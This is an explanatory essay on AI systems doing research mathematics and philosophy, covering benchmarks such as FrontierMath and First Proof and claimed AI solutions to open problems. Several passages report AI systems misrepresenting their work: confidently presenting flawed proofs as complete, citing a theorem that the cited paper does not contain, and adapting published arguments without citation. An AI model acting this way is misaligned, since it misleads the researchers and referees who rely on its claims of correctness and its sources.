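# AI research in mathematics and philosophy: what academics expected and what the evidence shows

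## What counts as research in mathematics and in philosophy

Research in mathematics and philosophy consists mostly of written reasoning, and academics in both fields judge a paper by its argument. Large language models are AI systems that learn from text to predict and produce text, so they work in the same medium. Academics in both fields now argue over whether systems built on these models can do original research. The answer depends on what each field counts as research and how its members tell good work from bad. Mathematicians nearly always come to agree on whether a proof is correct, but philosophers agree much less often on whether a thesis is true.

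### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

A conjecture is a precise statement that people believe or suspect but have not proved. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives 41, 43, 47 and 53 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3. These are all prime numbers (divisible only by 1 and themselves), and the values stay prime through n = 39. Someone who had computed those forty values might well conjecture that the formula always gives a prime.

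This conjecture is false because at n = 40 the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. A single counterexample is enough to disprove it, even though it holds in forty other cases.

A weaker claim about the same formula, that its value is always odd, is true. The expression n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even and adding 41 makes it odd. This proves the claim for every n, which no list of cases could do. It is much harder to determine whether the formula yields infinitely many primes. Specialists had stated that question and, as of 2025, nobody was known to have answered it, which made it an open problem.

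A counterexample can also refute a step in a proof without refuting its conclusion. Suppose a student argues that n² + n + 41 is always odd because n² and n are both even. The case n = 3 refutes that step, but the value is still odd. In the terms of *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023), n = 3 is a local counterexample, while n = 40 is a global one because it refutes the conjecture that n² + n + 41 is always prime.

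### How mathematicians accept a result

Unlike the short proof above, published proofs leave out steps that a specialist is expected to fill in, because a proof with every detail would be too long for anyone to absorb. The missing steps can contain errors. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, studied how much checking takes place, using 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors. Editors often send a paper to only one referee, an anonymous specialist. Referees seldom read line by line, and instead check the parts they know are difficult and anything that looks suspicious. An earlier survey of 13 editors, which Greiffenhagen cites, found that only about half expected referees to check every detail. His interviewees talked mostly about highly ranked journals, so checking may well be lighter at lower-ranked ones.

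The author remains responsible for correctness. *Accepted proofs* (2023) describes the referee's duty as a serious effort to verify the details, not a guarantee. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study still valued refereeing because it "adds a bit of certainty", but they regarded publication as an early step. A result becomes secure when other mathematicians have used it for years without problems.

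Specialists often form a view of a proof well before the formal check ends. Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* cites Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts quickly believed on the strength of its main ideas. Two referees spent a summer checking the details, emailing Wiles daily. The experts were right about the strategy, but the check exposed a real gap in the proof, which Wiles and Richard Taylor needed about a year to close.

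Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, describes five stages in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having the community digest and accept it, and putting it into textbooks in its most natural form. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable.

Software can now verify a proof more strictly than a referee can. A formal proof traces each step back to the axioms, and *Proof in the time of machines* (2023) likens this to a child who will not stop asking why. In formalisation, an author translates a statement and its proof into a language such as Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and the software checks that each step follows. A successful check certifies the statement as written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that it is the intended statement.

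### What a philosophy paper contributes

A philosophy paper usually defends a thesis, a claim that a reasonable opponent could reject. Sometimes the contribution is a new argument for a thesis others already hold, an objection to one, or a distinction between two things that earlier authors treated as the same. It can also be a formal result, such as a proof that several attractive moral principles contradict one another. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, say a philosopher's main tasks include arguing for conclusions, finding plausible alternatives to a position, detecting errors in reasoning and formulating worthwhile questions.

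They also give a short argument: There could be a physical duplicate of me that is not conscious. If such a duplicate is possible, then eliminative materialism (roughly, the doctrine that the mental states of everyday talk do not exist) is false. So eliminative materialism is false. A first-year logic student can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but philosophers dispute the premises. One denies that the duplicate is possible. Another argues that the first premise is supported only as a claim about what people can imagine, not about what could exist. A third accepts that the duplicate is possible but denies that this bears on eliminative materialism.

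Philosophy has counterexamples too, but they depend on the reader's judgment. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of his cases, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job himself, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but most philosophers judge that it is not knowledge. Anyone can confirm the 1681 counterexample by multiplying, but no calculation can settle a disagreement about whether Smith's belief is knowledge.

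Referees in philosophy therefore rely on questions they can answer without settling whether the thesis is true. They ask whether the conclusion follows and whether an opponent would have to take the premises seriously. They also look for objections a specialist would raise and for earlier papers that made the same point. Competent referees can disagree about any of these judgments.

Philosophers also disagree about what would count as progress in their field. Clay and Ontiveros use the philosopher Lewis Ross's definition, under which the field progresses when philosophers learn more philosophical truths or get further through intermediate stages, such as spotting errors and finding arguments. Others care only about perennial questions, such as whether God exists, or only about propositions that nobody had considered before. Because there is no agreed list of philosophical truths to count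 against, in practice people can observe only the intermediate stages.

### Three kinds of contribution

Much of the research in both fields answers questions that somebody has already posed. Some of it builds theory by creating definitions, methods or new questions. Somebody also has to decide which questions deserve the effort. This contribution is easy to overlook because it rarely gets its own paper.

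In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Gowers distinguishes mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand mathematics from those who understand mathematics in order to solve problems. He stresses that the difference is one of priorities and that everyone does some of both. One of his examples shows how the two overlap. Every pair among N points is joined by a red or a blue line, and the question is how large N can be before some k points must have all the lines between them in one colour. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős showed that N can reach about 2 to the power k/2. He coloured each line by the toss of a coin and worked out the expected number of single-coloured groups of k points. If that number is below one, at least one colouring has no such group. Gowers says the result is famous because it taught a generation to try random choices, which made problems that had looked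 impossible almost trivial, and not because it was difficult or ended a long search.

The differences between these kinds are clearer in Thurston's career. As a young man he rapidly proved the major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. He denied that the subject was exhausted. His papers were hard to follow, and he had given people answers when they wanted understanding. Later he conjectured that all three-dimensional spaces of a certain broad type have a geometric structure, and it took topologists a while just to see what the conjecture meant and why it mattered. Thurston complained that the popular picture of mathematics, in which people move from definitions to theorems to proofs, leaves out where the questions come from.

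The essay *Math after AI* gives a practical reason why solving open problems carries such prestige: it is the easiest way to verify that someone has done something both new and interesting. Specialists have already shown that the problem is interesting by taking it up. Most papers address problems whose interest has not been established in this way. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, argues that their writers have to persuade readers that the problem was worth posing and that their angle on it is a good one. His evidence is partly his own experience, including a long discussion with referees over whether to split one paper in two, during which nobody questioned the proofs. Greiffenhagen's interviews are consistent with this. At the most prestigious journals, editors first collect "quick opinions" on whether a result matters, and only then ask a referee whether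 it is right.

The same division holds in philosophy. Gettier answered a standing question about the definition of knowledge. John Rawls built a theory of justice around people who choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Derek Parfit got moral philosophers to take seriously the question of how many people there should be, and many have worked on it since.

### Who did what

The phrase "an AI proved it" can describe very different events, depending on who chose the problem, who supplied the main idea, who wrote the text, and who checked it. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose separate scales for making similar distinctions. They devised the scales for information theory, the mathematics of communication, but nothing in them is specific to that field.

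| Stage | Levels that Tian and Narayanan distinguish |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | by a human; refined by AI; originated by AI |
| Finding a solution | direct prompting; sustained dialogue with a human; automated search with tools and repeated evaluation |
| Checking the reasoning | no complete check; authors or collaborators; independent expert; proof assistant |
| Certifying computations | none needed; ordinary numerical evidence; rigorous certificate; certificate that others have reproduced or formally verified |
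| Writing it up | machine-led; AI draft that authors revise; human-led |

A paper can rate high on one scale and low on another, and its result is only as trustworthy as the weakest step it depends on. For example, a flawless computation is not enough reason to trust a theorem if nobody has checked the reasoning that connects the two.

The second row records how the human and the system interacted, which does not always show who had the idea, because a single short prompt may contain the decisive insight or only the problem. Tian and Narayanan refuse to express the split as a percentage, since time, text and originality would each give a different number. They ask authors to name the lemma or construction that came from the system. This seems right, and it allows a usable definition of an autonomous result as one whose main idea and argument came from the AI system after a human had only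 stated the problem.

A single scale of autonomy blurs differences in how much the researcher contributes. At the highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for working scientists, a researcher brings an idea or a question, the AI system works on it for hours or days, and the researcher verifies the outcome and decides what merits publication. This level includes researchers who supply partial results and failed strategies as well as those who supply only a well-posed question, though only the latter case could lead to an autonomous result.

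### Two invented cases

Suppose a specialist publishes a conjecture that four colours are always enough to colour the nodes of a certain kind of network so that no two linked nodes match. She gives an AI system only the statement of the conjecture. It returns a network of this kind with 60 nodes and an argument that four colours are not enough for it. A colleague who had no part in the work confirms this with a separate program, and the specialist writes the paper.

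The counterexample answers a posed question. A human chose the question, wrote the whole paper and arranged the check, but the result is still autonomous because the main idea came from the system. If she had told it to search among networks with a particular symmetry, and it had found the example there, the idea would be partly hers. If she now works out which feature of the network causes the failure and defines a new class of networks that lack it, she is building theory. The system would get credit for choosing the question only if she had asked it just for something worth knowing about networks, and specialists agreed that what it proposed was worth knowing.

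In the other case, a philosopher wonders whether a promise still binds once the person who received it has forgotten it. He thinks it doesn't, and puts this view to an AI system. The output distinguishes between having the power to demand the promised act and being owed it, and suggests that the person may have lost the first but not the second. He changes his mind and builds a paper around the distinction. The system drafts two sections, he rewrites them, and a journal accepts the paper on the advice of two referees.

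He chose the problem, and he and the system each wrote part of the text. The system produced the main idea, but only after he gave it a thesis to argue against, so the result doesn't count as autonomous. The paper answers a question. It would begin to build theory if its distinction also clarified debts, wills and apologies, which philosophers had treated separately. The mathematical and philosophical cases differ most in how the result can be checked. The two referees could confirm that the argument is coherent and that the distinction looked new to them, but not that the promise is binding.

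### How developers train current models

Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, a program feeds the model a huge amount of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The program then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that came next in the text. Next, people write sample answers or pick the better of two, and further training makes answers like these more likely.

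Developers then use reinforcement learning for much of the training in mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. A checkable reward is a score that comes from an automatic test of the output. For example, if the task is to find the smallest n at which n² + n + 41 is not prime, a program can compare the reply with 40. If the task is to prove in Lean that the value is always odd, Lean can check the proof. Developers can repeat this millions of times without anyone reading the attempts. Comparison with a known answer gives full marks to a lucky guess, however. Lean tests the whole argument, but somebody must formalise the statement first.

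*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) observes that softer parts of mathematics, such as the motivation for pursuing a result or the trial and error behind a proof, are harder to verify automatically and so less suited to reinforcement learning. Pretraining also helps less with these parts, because mathematicians mostly publish successful proofs without the failed attempts. Training AI to build theories and choose questions is therefore difficult even within mathematics, and this is separate from the dispute over whether philosophy has anything comparable to automatic verification. Developers can have a second model grade open-ended work against a written standard, but the grader's errors then affect the reward.

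## Tests of AI on research-level mathematics problems

Companies announce which problems their AI systems solve, but rarely which ones they fail to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom call such successes "a numerator without a denominator" in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They build on Tao's complaint that outsiders often cannot tell how much an announced proof cost, how much mathematicians guided the system, or how much of the argument was already in the literature.

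A test can avoid most of these problems if its organisers fix the questions and rules beforehand and report every attempt. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs three tests of this kind, and a group of mathematicians runs another, First Proof. Each of the four tests has a different method of checking answers, which limits the questions it can include.

| Test | Source of the problems | Solution known beforehand? | What a system submits | Check |
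|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | mathematicians, writing for the test | yes, unpublished | a final answer | a program compares it with the right answer |
| First Proof | mathematicians' current research | yes, unpublished | a written proof | expert referees (since the second round) |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | mathematicians | no | an object, such as a curve | a purpose-built program, then a mathematician |
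| FrontierMath Erdős | problems that Erdős posed or popularised | no | a proof or disproof in Lean | a proof checker |

Final-answer grading ignores how a system reached its answer. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a First Proof entry from June 2026 that shows how much this can matter. The problem asked for a proof or disproof that a certain random process has at most one invariant distribution, meaning a distribution of states that stays the same over time. The claim is true, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered that it was, so a program that compared final answers would have given the entry full marks. But all three referees rejected its purportedly complete proof. The proof used a published result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere" (with negligible exceptions), and those exceptions were the main difficulty.

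Final-answer grading takes almost no effort to repeat for each new model, whereas First Proof needed 30 referees to judge 39 entries.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath consists of several hundred unpublished problems in four tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model can run Python code while it works and must submit a short function that returns the answer, often a whole number. The model can use up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem. A correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero.

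*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini had the best Tier 4 score in July 2025, at 6.3%. Epoch AI normally scores models only on the problems it keeps private. There were 48 of these, so 6.3% is three correct answers.

Scores from before and after June 2026 are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI changed the problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The June version of Tier 4 corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and dropped 7, leaving 43. A model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so the earlier scores may have been too low. But the faulty problems explain little of o4-mini's low score. Even if it had been impossible to score on any of the 19 faulty problems, o4-mini's three correct answers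 would have given it only about 10% on the other 31.

Test conditions have also varied. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* compares runs in which models could search the web. Epoch AI considers this fair because the problems are not public. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in one of these runs and six in a separate run on Epoch AI's usual setup, for a total of eight different problems.

There is also a conflict of interest, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. This could have helped its models, but the results suggest it was not decisive, since five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI.

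### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research, with encrypted answers. They wrote in *First Proof* (2026) that nobody yet knew how well AI systems could solve such questions without an expert's help. Most of the ten were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a main theorem. All ten had proofs of at most five pages that had never appeared online. Anyone could enter, and entrants had about a week to answer.

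The organisers had tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, these public models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI entered an unreleased model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that at least six of its solutions had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI had withdrawn its claim about problem 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, which left five. That number is OpenAI's own estimate, based on expert feedback, because the organisers did not grade the February entries.

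It is also unclear how many of the five were autonomous. OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI conceded that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation. The organisers prohibited mathematical help from humans but did not enforce the rule. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls the human input a clear breach of the rules. It also quotes a journalist who observed that several outside entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues with a system, which mathematicians then checked.

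For the second batch, the organisers ran every test themselves. Harvard FAS reports that they turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models and accepted only systems that anyone could in principle use. One of the four systems was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three, from academic teams, were harnesses, which are programs that call a public model many times on the same problem. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human input.

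The ten new problems had human proofs of at most eight pages. Their contributors had first tried them on several other models for up to 30 minutes each, and none of the models solved any of the final ten, so the set is somewhat harder than a random sample of such lemmas. Two or three referees judged each entry without knowing which system had produced it. An entry passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning corrections so easy that nobody would need to review them.

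Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing entry. The time contributors had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether any entry would pass. Problem 6, in lattice theory, had taken two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort, yet two systems gave essentially flawless proofs. Larry Guth had solved problem 4, in geometry, in about two weeks, using a third of his working time, but no system came close. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's entry on that problem cited one of Guth's own papers for a theorem that the paper does not contain and that was essentially the statement to be proved.

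Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to do best on problems that resembled results already in the literature. Problem 2 was a variant of one that Richard Schwartz had solved and published, and all three passing entries adapted his argument. Two of them did not cite his paper, and the organisers write that they would have flagged such an entry for plagiarism if a human had submitted it. But some of the work was new. The invariant-distribution problem had taken its contributors four to five weeks, and a harness called ProofCouncil solved it by a different route that gave a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

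An answer could pass without being complete. Problem 3 was to determine for which probabilities p a certain inequality holds. The contributors had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil passed by proving it for some other values, including every p of the form 1/k, and by giving counterexamples for nearly all p above 1/3.

The third batch, in October 2026, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and changed the scoring. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an entry counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Declining to answer scored zero, so a system could do better by declining than by submitting a bad proof. The October figures below are from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and the June figures are a count of the editors' decisions.

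| System | Passed, June 2026 | Correct, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model without a harness | 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ProofCouncil | 6 (mainly GPT-5.5 Pro) | 9 (GPT-6 Astra and others) |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | – |
| Princeton Momus | 1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | – |
| MerLean | – | 4 (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Anthropic Siege | – | 3 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Humanize | – | 0 (Kimi K3) |

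Each of the ten October problems was solved by at least one system. In its press release, First Proof (2026) credits ProofCouncil with two more correct answers than in June, although the table shows three more. The discrepancy is probably due to problem 6, because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers stopped ProofCouncil from submitting an answer to it in June. The organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* accordingly gave the best system "six or seven" out of ten.

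The rise between June and October is hard to interpret exactly because both the problems and the scoring were new. Comparisons within a batch are more reliable, and they show that harnesses have mixed effects. In October, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone but cost $1,888, compared with $36. MerLean, also built on GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer than the model alone. In June, the UCLA harness solved the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at about forty times the cost.

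Kimi K3 was the only open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Every Humanize entry contained major errors, and the referees judged Humanize generally less capable than the best model of December 2025. Siege declined to answer five problems and solved three of the other five. Citation remained a weakness even for the leading systems. The referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

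### Problems that nobody had solved

Each First Proof problem has a short solution that its contributor already knows. Epoch AI built FrontierMath: Open Problems to test whether AI systems could also solve problems that no one has solved, and launched the full version with 50 of them in July 2026. The solution to each is an object that is hard to find but easy to check. For example, one problem requires a curve of a particular type with an unusually large symmetry-like property, and a program that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* calls a verifier can test any candidate. Each model gets four attempts per problem, with web search and a limit of a million output tokens, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). A mathematician must confirm any solution the verifier accepts before it counts towards the headline total.

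Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so they do not fit this format. The required object may also not exist. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Epoch AI's estimate that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable, or 5 to 20 of the 50. A low score could therefore reflect impossible problems as well as weak models. Epoch AI also removed two problems in July because the verifiers for them could not reliably identify a correct solution. OpenAI is the only organisation to have bought access to the verifiers, and it could in principle use them to screen its own attempts.

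FrontierMath Erdős accepts either a proof or a disproof in Lean, which avoids the problem of objects that may not exist. In August 2026, Thomas Bloom, a University of Manchester mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems online, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were still open. He looked for the most interesting and apparently difficult ones, and included only those whose solution by a human would have earned a paper in a high-level journal.

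Epoch AI then gave five models one attempt at each conjecture. An attempt ended once the model had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 2.9%. It found a counterexample to a conjecture about infinite networks and proved one about the prime factors of sums. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

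Two successes are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the 68 problems were a random sample of similar problems, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 10%. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it because its true cost, $405, was over budget. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the software charged it at a cheaper model's rates, which allowed it to spend nearly twice the intended budget.

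Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports further attempts with GPT-6 Astra that used larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, the model solved 5 of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| | Fixed-budget run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures solved | 2 of 68 (2.9%) | 5 of 68 (7.4%) |
| Computing cost | roughly $20,000 | over $220,000 |
| Cost per conjecture solved | roughly $10,000 | over $44,000 |

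The 7.4% does not measure how likely an attempt is to succeed, because Epoch AI tried some conjectures more often than others and changed the conditions as it went. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $5,000 in total, so about 98% of the money went on attempts that failed. Counting only what the five proofs cost to produce would make the method look much cheaper than it was. The repeated attempts show that the two solutions in the fixed-budget run were not flukes, since the model disproved the conjecture about networks in all six attempts and proved the one about prime factors in all four.

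The 2.9% may understate the model's mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, for example if the proof rests on published theorems that nobody has formalised. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model had solved an Erdős problem that was not in the test. The written proof was 18 pages long, and a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

The list of unsolved conjectures has shrunk quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), someone had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed to have solved 372 of about 4,000 problems it had tried, or 9%. Knowing how many problems it tried makes it possible to calculate a success rate, but OpenAI ran the attempts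 itself and published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

A success rate also depends on who picks the problems. Bloom had criticised the use of his whole catalogue as a benchmark, because many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. His selection addresses that objection, but he calls it very personal, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of his. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, a study from October 2026, instead tests models on a random sample of conjectures from recent papers, whether or not anyone considers them important.

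In all of these tests, a person chooses the question. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. First Proof supplies those statements to the system. Abouzaid and colleagues consider discovering good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proof, but in June 2026 they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to test whether an AI system can make such discoveries.

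## Open mathematical problems that AI systems have solved or claim to have solved

The best-known results in AI mathematics came from outside these tests. Companies, and mathematicians using their models, tried AI systems on famous open problems and announced any answers the systems produced. They rarely report failures, but their announcements are the best guide to the hardest problems that AI systems can solve. The early announcements, in late 2025, concerned minor questions, some of which already had published answers.

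### Erdős problems, October 2025 to May 2026

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, who runs the catalogue of these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom marked a problem "open" if he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which was useful, but it had proved nothing new. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake.

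The same thing happened on a smaller scale that Christmas. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, believing it was the first open Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977.

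By 4 January 2026 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier proof. Aristotle, a system built by the startup Harmonic, certified the logic. The pair chose the problem and wrote the prompts. The model made little progress if they told it the problem was unsolved, so they made the problem sound easier than it was.

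Price also developed a routine in which he asked one chatbot session for a solution, had a new session check it, and repeated this until the solution seemed to work. He used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196, on the possible size of primitive sets, which are collections such as 4, 6 and 9 in which no number divides another. Nature (2026) reports that the proof's strategy surprised specialists, unlike the strategies in earlier AI solutions. Price has no formal training in mathematics and could not verify the proof himself. He and Barreto published it in May with Terence Tao, Jared Lichtman and other mathematicians.

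In December 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem outside Erdős's list without human help, using techniques from an unexpected part of algebraic geometry. The division of work is clearer here than for the Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, Schmitt's paper labels every paragraph as human-written or AI-written and links to the prompts, so readers can check the claim of autonomy. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

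Companies searched the catalogue more systematically. In January a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures marked "open" and reported four new solutions and nine old ones that people had forgotten. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Bloom was surprised that most of the new solutions up to then had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models.

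### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a 10 by 10 grid with neighbours one unit apart, each of the ten rows and ten columns has nine such pairs, for a total of 180. A square grid of n points spaced this way has about 2n such pairs.

Rescaling the grid gives more unit distances. Two points a knight's move apart (two steps in one direction and one step across) are √5 apart, and the same 10 by 10 grid contains 288 such pairs. If the grid shrinks until √5 becomes 1, all 288 are unit distances. In larger grids, some distances occur in many more directions, and choosing the best one as the unit gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where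 o(1) tends to zero as n grows.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had achieved a polynomial improvement, meaning one that keeps the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount δ. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof constructs n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. The proof did not give a value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that it can be 0.014. With that value, each point is at distance 1 from at least n^0.014 others on average, which is about 25 when n is 10^100 and 100 trillion when n is 10^1000.

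The advantage over Erdős's grid appears only at enormous sizes. Even when n has a million digits, log log n is only about 15, so the grid's exponent would still be about 1.07 if C were 1. But the conjecture was about growth as n tends to infinity, and an exponent that stays a fixed amount above 1 eventually overtakes one that shrinks toward 1.

The construction builds on an old idea, which is to treat the points of the grid as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The number 5 is prime among ordinary integers but factors here as (2 + i)(2 − i), and these factors correspond to knight's moves. Multiplying several primes of this kind gives a distance that occurs in more directions. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems that have more symmetries, and therefore more pairs of points at distance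 one.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of unit distances falls as a measure of the number system called its root discriminant rises. The proof therefore uses a class field tower, an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems whose root discriminants stay bounded. Number theorists had known since the 1960s that such towers exist, but nobody had used them successfully on this problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suggested in the same article that mathematicians had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture.

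OpenAI was evaluating a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. OpenAI says the model produced the argument without further help, which would make the result autonomous. Nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom, Sawin and Wood, then checked the proof and wrote a shorter and somewhat more general version. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that if a human had written a paper with this proof, he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals, "without any hesitation". *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that takes two older theorems as given.

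The original question is still partly open, because the true exponent could lie anywhere from about 1.014 to 1.333. The upper figure comes from the best known upper bound, which dates from 1984 and is of the order of n^(4/3). *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) is one attempt to raise the lower figure.

Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues used related techniques to disprove a different Erdős conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture says that no large set of numbers can have both few different pairwise sums and few different pairwise products. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 sums but 42 products, while the ten powers of two from 1 to 512 have 55 sums but only 19 products. The four mathematicians constructed sets in which both counts grow more slowly than the conjecture allows, though it remains open for whole numbers. This reuse is better evidence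 of the proof's value than its difficulty is, since a difficult proof may not help solve other problems.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A map takes each point to another point. For example, one map on the plane sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its inverse takes the output (u, v) back to the input, (u − v², v). Both the map and its inverse are polynomials (sums of products of the variables).

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches area or volume near each point. In this example, the first output changes at rate 1 with x and at rate 2y with y, while the second changes at rates 0 and 1, so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 at every point. By contrast, the map that sends x to x² has a stretching factor of 2x, which varies from point to point and is zero at x = 0. This map has no inverse because 3 and −3 both go to 9.

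In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture says that it must. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) prints it in full. It sends (x, y, z) to three outputs:

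- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. Working this out by hand is tedious, but a computer algebra program does it almost instantly, and every term that contains x, y or z cancels. It remains to show that two inputs share an output. At (0, 0, −1/4) nearly every term vanishes and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2) the quantity 1 + xy is −1/2, so

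- f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

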